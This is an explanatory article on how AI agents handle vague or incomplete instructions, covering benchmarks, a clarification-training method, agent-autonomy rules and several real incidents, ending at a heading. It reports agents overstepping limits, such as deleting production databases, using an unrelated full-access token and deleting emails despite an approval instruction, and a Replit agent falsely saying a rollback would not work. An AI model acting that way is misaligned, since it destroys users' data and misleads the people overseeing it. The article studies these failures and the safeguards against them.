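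A report can answer the wrong question and still cite sources that support its claims, so checking the citations would not reveal the problem. One question concerned a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the question no longer mentioned surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. Across the experiment, the cited sources supported the agents' claims about as often as they did with the full questions.

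Stating an assumption did not reliably help either. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that didn't notice a gap. Agents probably notice the larger gaps, which are also harder to fill by guessing, so this doesn't show that stating the assumption did harm. A stated assumption may still help the user, who can see what went wrong and correct it, though with a long report the correction comes after the agent has done all the work.

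### Which findings hold for newer models

LHAW's models are about a year old. *AM-Bench* tested more recent ones, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, and they still succeeded much less often when information was missing. They also rarely asked about unclear constraints. When a task didn't mention a restriction, agents finished it 77.5% of the time and broke the restriction every time they finished. This is a harsh test because the agents weren't told the rule, but they could have asked what they were allowed to use.

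How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. With three of the harnesses, agents asked in an average of 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with incomplete instructions. With the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6%. Changing the harness could therefore make the same model ask far more or far less often.

*NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including some of the newest, on tasks with NFTs, digital tokens that record who owns something. For example, a user might ask an agent to let someone else use a token but not say whether to transfer it, rent it out or just approve the other person to move it. The agent should then ask before changing anything. Ten of the models did so in at most 30% of the artificially constructed tasks that called for a question. The other five did better, so not every model tested has this weakness, at least in this narrow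 field.

### Training a model to ask: CIGAsk

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers teaches it little about asking questions. A good question goes unrewarded if the model then makes a careless mistake, and a lucky guess earns the full reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a training method that separately rewards asking a useful question and asking only when one is needed.

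Their main test consists of questions about company accounts. In one example, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward", the past losses that a company can deduct from future taxable income. The table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, and the correct answer is 73,260. Training works like this:

1. The model makes five attempts at the question. In each, it may ask the user something before it answers.
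2. GPT-4o plays the user. It is told which year the user means but not to give any figures, and it has to push back on vague questions. "Which period are you asking about?" gets the reply "as of December 31, 2019". "Could you provide more context?" gets nothing useful.
3. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, measures how much the reply helped.
4. The model gives its final answer and earns a reward for how closely it matches the correct one.
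5. A bonus or penalty depends on whether the question needed clarifying.
6. Training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely in future.

The measure in step 3 is called information gain:

IG = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

As a made-up example, suppose the frozen copy gives 73,260 a probability of 0.3 without the reply and 0.9 with it. The gain is log(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.1. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the question scores about 0.33. A vague question that leaves the probability at 0.3 scores zero.

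Information gain can't teach the model to ask in the first place, because an attempt without a question has no reply to measure. The bonus in step 5 does that:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Question is ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Question is clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Asking scores 0.6 more than not asking when the question is ambiguous and only 0.3 less when it is clear, so the bonus favors asking.

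Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Before training, when a prompt let it choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. After training, it asked on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Its answer score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 0.48 to 0.80.

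The model still asked many needless questions. Only about 16% of the questions in the data are ambiguous. Out of every 1,000 questions, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so roughly 60% of its interruptions would be unnecessary. The same method did much better on another small model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on about 81% of the ambiguous questions and only 3% of the clear ones. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 130 useful interruptions and 26 needless ones, with nearly the same answer score.

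Removing each reward had a different effect. Without the bonus, Qwen asked about only 17% of the ambiguous questions. Without the information gain reward, it still asked about 76% of them, but its answers after asking were worse. When the model in training scored its own questions instead of the frozen copy doing so, it asked about only 23% of the ambiguous questions, and its answer score fell to 0.61. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

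Deng and colleagues use a similar reward for their clarifier, the small model that asks questions on a customer-service agent's behalf. Staying silent earns zero, and a question earns a positive reward only if the reply makes the customer's real goal more likely. Training cut the average number of questions per task from 4.2 to 1.3, while the agent's success rate rose from 14.9% to 17.8%. They also needed a strict simulated user, because a more helpful one reveals the goal in reply to any question, so the clarifier could earn the reward with vague questions.

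How often a model asks questions doesn't alone show how well it judges when to ask. In *CLEAT* (2026), which describes another training method, models that asked about similar shares of vague instructions differed substantially in how well they judged whether a question was needed.

### Estimating uncertainty without retraining

Most users of commercial models can't retrain them. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, changes only the prompt. Before each action, the model writes two estimates between 0 and 1: how incomplete the request is and how likely the next action is to help. If the estimate of incompleteness is 0.5 or more, the agent asks the user.

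Suppose a user says "find me a shirt". An agent with a single confidence score might report low confidence because the shop sells hundreds of similar shirts, or because the user didn't mention a colour. More searching may solve the first problem, but only the user can solve the second. With a separate score for each, the agent can tell which problem it has.

Matsnev tested five models in an online shop and a simulated household, and removed details from half of the tasks. The method was better at deciding when to ask than a prompt with a single confidence score. Its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed and needless questions, was about 0.28 higher on average.

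The absolute results are less impressive, with an average F1 of 0.68 in the household and 0.46 in the shop. An agent that asked every time would score about 0.67, because half the tasks were incomplete and it would catch all of them while being right half the time. The share of correct decisions, which is easier to interpret, averaged 68% in the household and 49% in the shop, the latter no better than chance. The models also varied widely. In the shop, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on about 83% of the incomplete requests and GPT-5.1 on about 11%.

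The longer prompt may also have distracted the models slightly. Average success across all the tests was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for the single score. In some failed runs, the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task.

CIGAsk and Matsnev's prompt were tested on different tasks, so their scores can't be compared directly. The prompt is much easier to try, but a builder should first test it on the agent's model and the kind of request the agent will handle. Neither method accounts for how bad a mistake would be, while the rule from the flight example does.

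### What simulated users can show about real ones

LHAW, CIGAsk and the experiments by Deng and colleagues all use a language model to play the user. This makes thousands of trials affordable and gives every agent the same source of answers. The method works well for testing whether an agent notices a gap and asks about the right thing, provided the simulated user answers correctly. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a very small model as the simulated user, its reply was consistent with the user's intention in only one of the eight cases they checked. The agent they trained with it asked for clarification on 46% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 87% when they used GPT-4o.

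Even a capable simulator can misstate how often agents succeed with real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real users with 31 simulators on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The simulators created an "easy mode" that inflated the agents' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real users expressed dissatisfaction. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and not good enough on the hardest ones. The recoveries in LHAW, such as Opus 4.5's rise from 47% to 78%, therefore may not predict results with real users, though they are good evidence that the missing information mattered.

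LHAW's simulated user also has the original instruction, so it can supply the missing detail as soon as the agent asks. A real traveller may not have decided whether to stay for the weekend. They may misunderstand the question, answer only half of it or reply the next morning. A language model can easily answer several questions bundled into one message, but a person reading them on a phone between meetings may give up.

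Simulated users provide the least evidence about how much an agent's questions disrupt people. In the persona test, the executive was only a sentence in the prompt, so Sonnet didn't save a real person any time by leaving out questions. To measure the disruption, researchers would need people to delegate real errands and do other work while the agent's questions arrive.

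## The PocketOS deletion and a test of agents that guess

In the experiments on missing information, a wrong assumption at worst lowered an agent's score. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent made a wrong assumption on a live system and deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking.

### What happened at PocketOS

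The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, PocketOS was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the software where developers test changes before customers see them, when it hit a credential mismatch. This means, roughly, that it was using a key the system didn't expect.

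The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's software. To do that, it needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, which customers rely on, and its backups.

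The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and by Sunday it had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in contact with Crane. Railway therefore had a usable copy all along, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still hadn't told Crane whether it could recover the data.

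Cooper blamed both a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and an old part of Railway's system that deleted data immediately. Railway has since changed that part so that deletions can be undone for 48 hours. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), it knew of no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate such apparent confessions from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can produce whatever seems likely to appease the user. A log of the agent's actions is better evidence because it can show whether the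 agent looked up what the volume contained, though not why it proposed deletion as the fix.

### The instruction, the token and the backups

Crane didn't publish the instruction, so it's hard to judge how clear it was. But nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so the deletion was outside the task even if the instruction was vague. Adding "work only in staging" might not have helped, because by its own account the agent assumed it was already doing that. "Ask me before you delete anything" would have addressed the mistake, if the agent had followed it.

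Cursor's built-in rules contained something similar. The agent quoted a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a tool for managing versions of a program's code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The rule's wording therefore has a gap, like the contract for peas that didn't mention hurricanes, but a human engineer would see that its purpose covers the deletion too.

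The agent should have asked even if it was nearly certain. Suppose losing the live database costs $100,000 and asking a question costs $5. By the rule from the flight example, the agent should act alone only if it is more than 99.995% sure (1 − 5/100,000). It had no basis for such confidence about a hosting service whose documentation it hadn't read.

The agent's wrong guess did damage because its token allowed the deletion. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. The two accounts conflict only in part, because these narrower tokens limit where a program can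 act, not what it can do there. If PocketOS needed the token to manage web addresses for its live service, a token limited to that service's environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

The design of the backups determined how much damage the deletion did. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", so the ordinary backups offered no protection against this kind of mistake. PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere. A person who deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the route the agent used did not allow this.

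The engineer Alexey Grigorev had a similar experience with Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop confused the agent about which system was real and which was safe to delete, and it erased a live website with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

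### Replit and the code freeze

Clearer instructions would not have prevented every such case. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building software with AI, and had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent any changes. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), which relied on Lemkin's posts. When asked about it, the agent wrote that it had violated explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

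The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns the database to an earlier state, would not work. It was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data. After an accident, users should check the recovery options themselves, because the agent that made the mistake may also be wrong about how to repair it.

The PocketOS agent guessed at something its instructions didn't cover, whereas the instruction at Replit was apparently clear. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded mainly by changing the system. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback, and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases protects live data whether an agent misunderstands an instruction or disregards it.

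### How UnderSpecBench varies an instruction

A handful of accidents can't show how often agents guess, or what makes them do it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called UnderSpecBench to measure this. It has 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. Each family is a simplified version of a real operation, based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

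For each family, Ji and colleagues wrote one precise instruction and derived 31 others from it by replacing parts of the wording. They varied how clearly the user states the intended action (four levels), how certain the target is (four levels) and how far the damage from a mistake could spread (two levels). This gives 32 instructions per family and 2,208 across the 69 families. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, so any difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

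One family asks the agent to delete a temporary sample of a dataset. The wordings below are invented to illustrate the method:

| What changes | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "Delete sample_03 from my test folder. It was temporary and I'm done with it." |
| Intent is less clear | "Can you deal with sample_03 in my test folder?" |
| Target is less certain | "Delete the old sample. It was temporary and I'm done with it." |
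| Damage could spread further | "Delete sample_03 from the shared folder that the live service uses." |
| All three | "Can you deal with the old sample in the shared folder?" |

Suppose the folder also contains sample_01 and sample_02, which a colleague still needs. An agent that deletes sample_01 has acted on the wrong target. An agent that empties the folder, or removes the right file with a command broad enough to delete others, has exceeded the scope of the request. The test counts a run as a safe success only if the agent does what the user wanted and nothing else. A program checks this by comparing the system before and after the run.

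LHAW, the earlier test with missing details, measured whether agents could still finish the job. The jobs in UnderSpecBench are easy to finish, but hard to finish without damaging anything else.

### How often the agents overstepped

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of three models and three harnesses. They switched off approval prompts, so nobody could stop an action before it happened.

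| Harness and model | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, when the agent acted | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

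In the paper's main result, agents crossed at least one boundary, by changing the wrong thing or changing too much, in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but the detailed results show that they exclude runs in which the agent took no action. Agents crossed a boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

Neither range predicts how often agents cause accidents at work. Only two of the 32 wordings in each family state both the action and the target precisely, and most users are usually more precise than that. Real workplaces also have background information that could identify the target, and people who approve actions. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, so larger and newer ones may do better. But Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's flagship when it deleted PocketOS's database, which suggests that a strong model alone is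 not enough to prevent such accidents.

DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and also crossed the most boundaries, because it acted in 83% of runs, while the other models acted in about half. A company that counted only completed tasks would choose DeepSeek-v4 and would also get more unwanted deletions than with any of the others.

### Uncertain targets and signs of danger

Vagueness about the target did by far the most harm. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. When it used the vaguest phrases, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were, and the share of those runs in which the agent acted on the wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vagueness about the intent had a weaker effect, reducing safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%.

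For example, if a user writes "deal with sample_03", the agent can open the file, see that it is temporary, and conclude that the user probably wants to delete it. If the user writes "delete the old sample", the folder may contain three old samples and nothing to show which one the user means. Ji and colleagues found in the logs that agents picked a plausible candidate from the surroundings and went ahead. Naming the exact target is therefore the easiest precaution a user can take, although it wouldn't have helped Crane, whose agent decided on its own to delete something.

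Signs of danger barely changed how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when the instruction placed the work on a shared or live system. The quality of their actions didn't change either. The rule from the flight example depends on both confidence and the possible loss. These agents responded only somewhat to how unsure they should be, and hardly at all to how much was at stake.

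Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask ("Which sample?"), while danger doesn't point to any particular missing fact to ask about. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The design may also understate the agents' caution because only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected a supposedly live system would have found the same files as before. The vaguer levels of intent also included hints that the system was live, so part of the fall in how often agents acted at those levels, from 72.3% to 58.5% of runs, could be a reaction to danger.

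How often agents exceeded the scope also depended on the kind of work. On tasks that change one limited object, such as a file or a branch, they did so in 14% to 38% of runs. The rate was 60% for deploying software and directing its traffic, and 77% for managing infrastructure and monitoring. Those systems have shared controls, so an agent trying to silence one false alarm may edit a setting that silences every alarm. The 77% figure comes from few tasks, but the PocketOS agent also did its damage on live infrastructure.

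### What a built-in way to ask changed

Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex, the harness made by the model's developer, and in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode. In OpenCode, it more often stopped with a plan or a trial run and no clear question. Ji and colleagues think the model asks more often in Codex because that harness gives it a dedicated tool for asking. But the two harnesses differ in other ways, and nobody tested this explanation by running the same harness with and without the tool.

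The extra questions also didn't prevent the harmful actions. Codex-5.1-mini crossed a boundary in about 32% of runs in each harness, while its safe successes fell from 25.3% in OpenCode to 15.5% in Codex. It seems to have asked mostly where it would otherwise have stopped or acted correctly. A tool for asking is therefore useful to someone who would rather get a question than silence, but it is weak protection against an agent that is confidently wrong. The scoring gives no credit for what the agent could have done after an answer, so these figures probably understate the benefit of asking.

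Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses and DeepSeek-v4 almost never did, so Ji and colleagues conclude that the tendency to ask depends mainly on the model. AM-Bench's results, from newer models and other harnesses, suggested the opposite. A builder can't rely on either finding and has to test the specific combination of model and harness.

### Narrow permissions and reversible actions

If an agent might guess wrong and might not ask first, the system around it has to limit the damage. The most direct way is to give the agent only the permissions its task requires. The PocketOS deletion would have failed with a token that could only change web addresses.

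People often create broad tokens because it is easiest, as Railway admits happened here. A narrow token also protects little if the agent can read a file containing a broader one. Railway now recommends a connection for AI tools in which the user chooses the projects and the system issues short-lived tokens that aren't stored on the user's disk. But narrow permissions can't prevent an agent from choosing the wrong permitted action. An agent that has to delete old samples needs permission to delete samples, and it can still delete the wrong one.

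Making actions reversible deals with that case. If the agent sent the same request today, Railway's 48-hour delay would let Crane undo it. An undo also means the agent should ask the user fewer questions. If a wrong deletion causes, say, $500 worth of disruption instead of a $100,000 loss, the threshold falls from 99.995% to 99%.

Someone still has to notice the mistake in time. The missing database was obvious at once, but a file that the company opens only at the end of each quarter could be gone for weeks before anyone looks for it. If an agent works unattended over a long weekend, 48 hours may pass before anyone reads its report. And some actions, such as emailing a customer or disclosing a password, cannot be undone.

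### Previews that an agent can't approve itself

Railway's dashboard can also collect changes and show them to the user before any take effect. If the agent's request had gone through such a preview, Crane could have refused it. But the preview has to show the consequences. "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?" would mean little to most people, but "Delete the live booking database and its backups?" would stop almost anyone. Previews also have to be rare enough to avoid approval fatigue.

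Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or replying to a text message or email. An agent can easily type a name. Replying to a text message is harder, but Instinct, the consumer agent, can already read verification codes. The confirmation has to go through a device or account that the agent can't use, which is harder to arrange as users connect more accounts to their agents.

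Ji and colleagues propose enforcing limits in the operating system, which could block a destructive command or require outside confirmation, whatever the model had decided. This would work well for commands run on a company's own computers. But the PocketOS deletion was a web request to another company, and to stop it, software on Crane's side would have had to recognise the request as a deletion.

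### Tracing each detail to its source

Another approach is the guardrail by She and colleagues, which traces each detail of an action back to the context. Applied to PocketOS, the check might look like this:

| Detail | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The mismatch stands in the way of the task | The agent's work in staging |
| Deleting a volume will fix it | Assumed |
| The volume belongs only to staging | Assumed |
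| The token may be used for this | Assumed, from a file unrelated to the task |

For the choice of tool, the guardrail requires that

ToolProven(t, q, D) = there are d in D and s such that SpecifiedBy(t, d) ∧ ContributeTo(s, q) ∧ RelevantTo(d, s)

As before, t is the tool, q the request and D the tool documentation. The condition holds if some document d describes the tool, some subtask s would advance the request, and the documented function is relevant to that subtask. Fixing the mismatch is arguably a subtask of Crane's request. But a function that permanently removes storage isn't evidently relevant to a wrong key, so the guardrail should block the deletion. The guardrail separately checks how the request is interpreted, which would also catch "delete the old sample" in a folder where three files could be the old sample.

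She and her colleagues did not test the guardrail on this incident, and it could fail. Coding agents usually have a general tool that runs any command, so the guardrail would have to determine what each command does. A detail can also have a source and still be wrong. An outdated note that labels the live volume "staging" would seem to support the agent's assumption, and only a query to Railway would expose the error.

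Language models make these judgements and sometimes get them wrong, as the guardrail's misses on WorkBench showed. The checks also take time and computing power before every action, though smaller models can reduce both. A builder could run the full check only on deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, and let the agent read files without it. The harness would then need a reliable list of what counts as a deletion, including deletions sent as ordinary web requests.

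## Proposed rules for how far an agent may go alone

Narrow permissions would have stopped the agent at PocketOS, but an agent with suitable permissions still has to choose among the actions they allow. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules on how their models should make these choices, and researchers have proposed ways to decide how much to leave to an agent. The developers' rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in its document that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect" them.

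### OpenAI: agree on a scope first

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. It added two principles for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). An agent should act only within a "scope of autonomy" agreed with the user, much as a consultant works from a written scope of work. It should also minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and tell the user about them.

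In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a scope of autonomy includes the costs the user will accept and the points at which the agent must pause, as well as the objects and actions in an instruction. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent lists its plan: non-stop flights from San Francisco, three nights near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000, and all reservations within 24 hours. The user can then approve every booking with a single yes. Asking this way is efficient because the user is still at the keyboard and can correct several guesses at once. But the list doesn't mention refund terms, so a user who cares about them has to notice that they are missing.

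Once the user has agreed to a scope, the agent must stay within it. If the agent concludes that going further would be better for the user, it can only ask for a wider scope. Every scope also needs an end time, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. That would keep the agent from indefinitely pursuing a standing goal the user has forgotten, such as Autopilot chasing an old laptop order.

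OpenAI recommended storing the scope as a structured record, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that software can enforce it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval, but it started deleting them. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) explains that her instruction had apparently dropped out of the model's context when the inbox grew too large for it. If the harness had kept the instruction in a separate record, it could have blocked the deletions whatever the model's context contained.

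OpenAI released a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The rule about controlling side effects moved from the "root" level, which nobody can override in a conversation, to the user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. This may make little practical difference, since users could already agree to a wide scope. The root level still includes a related rule that models should treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even in what looks like a test. An agent that followed this rule would have had a reason to check before deleting a volume it believed was only for staging.

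The new version also gives more guidance on when to ask. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model should state its assumption or ask the user if something is unclear or sensitive, or if an action is costly. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. The user has approved such payments in general, but a new account number is a common sign of fraud.

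### Anthropic: read the request sensibly, pause before damage

*Claude's Constitution*, the current form of Anthropic's rules, published in January 2026, says Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. If a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask.

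Waiting for an answer during a long task can waste a lot of time, so Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid waiting, such as sending a question and continuing with other work, or making a choice that is easy to see and reverse. Claude should be especially careful with destructive actions. The time just before such an action is usually when pausing to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay.

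Anthropic generally prefers to develop a model's judgement and values rather than give it strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation, though it accepts that rules are more predictable. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and thinks the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has widened. But OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, so the two approaches differ in degree.

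### "Clear my schedule for Friday"

Suppose that on Wednesday a user tells an agent, "Clear my schedule for Friday." The calendar contains a team meeting, a call with a supplier, and a hospital scan that, according to an old email, the user waited four months for. The user may be leaving town, in which case the scan must be cancelled too, or may only want to clear work commitments in order to be at the hospital.

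Under OpenAI's rules, the agent could tell the user that it plans to decline the meeting and move the call, and ask whether to keep the scan. OpenAI also tells its models to assume that users have roughly the preferences of an average, reasonable person, and few people would casually give up a scan after such a wait. Under Anthropic's rules, the agent would be interpreting the request too literally if it cancelled the scan without asking, and too liberally if it moved the scan to a date it considers more convenient. The agent should ask about the scan and deal with the meeting and the call while it waits for an answer.

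Both sets of rules therefore lead to much the same behaviour. They also point the same way if the user doesn't reply in time. Say a wrongly cancelled scan would cost the user the equivalent of $2,000 in delay and worry, while failing to turn up would cost a $50 fee. If q is the chance that the user wants to cancel, the agent should do so only when

50q > 2,000(1 − q)

which means q must be above about 97.6%. "Clear my schedule" doesn't justify that much confidence, so the agent should leave the scan alone. The user can still cancel it on Friday morning, but may not be able to get it back.

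A harder version of the request is "Cancel everything on Friday, and don't check with me." Both companies want their models to respect people's decisions about their own lives, but the user may have been thinking only of work when they wrote "everything." OpenAI wants its models to point out consequences a person may have overlooked, without treating a guess about what the person would decide on reflection as their actual decision. That supports sending one short message about the scan despite the instruction. Neither company's general principles fully settle the matter. With these invented costs, the message is clearly worth sending, because it takes $5 worth of attention and could prevent a $2,000 mistake.

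The agent also has to write to the supplier, and it shouldn't mention the user's hospital appointment, even if that is the true reason. Cornelißen describes a similar example from the new Spec, in which a model must not reveal a user's pregnancy in a draft to colleagues. The agent shouldn't conclude that the user wants every Friday free either, since OpenAI tells its models not to turn a one-off request into a lasting preference.

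### Five roles for the user

The developers' rules mostly concern single decisions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) of the University of Washington, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe how a whole product can divide the work. They define five levels of autonomy by the role that remains for the user. The Friday request might go like this at each level:

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user has to do |
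|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Drafts a cancellation when asked | Choose every event to cancel and direct each step |
| 2. Collaborator | Handles the meeting while the user calls the hospital | Follow the shared work and take over where needed |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks what the user wants done about the scan | Be reachable and able to answer |
| 4. Approver | Clears the day alone, but needs a yes to cancel the scan | Judge a proposed action without having followed the work |
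| 5. Observer | Does everything, including any cancellation | Monitor the agent and stop it in time |

The user does less at each level, but the remaining work doesn't necessarily get easier. A consultant only has to know their own plans. An approver has to recognise a bad proposal, perhaps from a single line of text on a phone. An observer has to notice a problem while the agent is working, and needs a working off switch. Yue was effectively an observer once her agent ignored the approval rule, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to her computer.

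Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable model can work at level 1 if the builder wants the user to direct everything. A weak model can also run at level 5, which may be harmless if it only sorts copies of holiday photos.

One product may need several levels because a single job contains different kinds of action. Microsoft's Cowork makes the user a consultant when it asks which meetings matter, and an approver when it presents the changes. A sales agent such as Hunter could send routine follow-ups with the seller as an observer but need approval for discounts. The right level can also change as the user learns which tasks the agent does reliably.

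*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) criticises a different ladder, by the programmer Steve Yegge, for giving each person one number, which can't describe someone who supervises many agents at once. Any such scale has this problem. An approver who has time to read every request from one agent carefully may not have time with 20. Osmani suggests asking what level a task deserves and what checks would justify it.

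The idea of graded automation is much older than language models. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, worked on systems such as air traffic control. They divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and argued that each part can have its own degree of automation. For the Friday request, an agent could read the calendar and find the conflicts alone but leave the choice about the scan to the user.

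Their ten-point scale also includes an option that the five roles don't distinguish, in which the machine acts unless a human vetoes the action within a set time. An agent could write, "Unless you object by noon, I'll move the supplier call." This saves the user a reply and suits small, reversible changes. It would be a bad way to handle the scan, because the user may not have seen the message.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. The test would measure how little user involvement the agent needs to reach a required accuracy. An agent that does well only when someone answers its questions might qualify for level 3 but not level 4. Choosing the tasks is difficult, since an agent that clears calendars reliably may still be bad at managing databases.

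### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, argue for a firm upper limit on autonomy. Their scale measures how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between set paths, calls tools, and decides how many steps to take. At the top, a fully autonomous agent can write and run new code without limits that people have set beforehand.

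They argue that each step up this scale takes control away from people and increases the risks. A language model can produce a false statement at any level. A person may catch it, but if the model acts on it first, the mistake can affect files, money or someone's safety, and later steps may build on it. An attacker who hijacks a more autonomous agent can also do more damage. Mitchell and colleagues accept that agents can be useful, but conclude that the benefits of full autonomy don't justify these risks and that systems that keep some human control offer a better balance.

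They use a false alarm from 1980 as an example. American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews prepared for war. People checked the warning against other systems and found it was wrong. The case shows how valuable an independent human check can be when a mistake would be catastrophic. It is weaker evidence that office agents need such a check, because their mistakes are usually much smaller and sometimes reversible.

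The proposed ban on full autonomy would not affect most current products. Claude Code writes and runs its own code, but the harness normally restricts it. An agent that clears calendars at Feng and colleagues' level 5 may make individual decisions without a human but still be unable to act outside the calendar and mailbox, so it isn't fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition. The ban therefore doesn't settle whether that agent may cancel a scan without asking.

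One objection to their argument is that autonomy alone is a poor measure of risk. An agent that freely rearranges a folder of copies can do less harm than one that asks before every bank transfer but sometimes gets a careless yes. This is a good reason not to rank products by autonomy alone, but it doesn't defeat the argument for an upper limit, because an agent that can remove its own restrictions no longer has a narrow set of possible mistakes.

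### The case for fewer approvals

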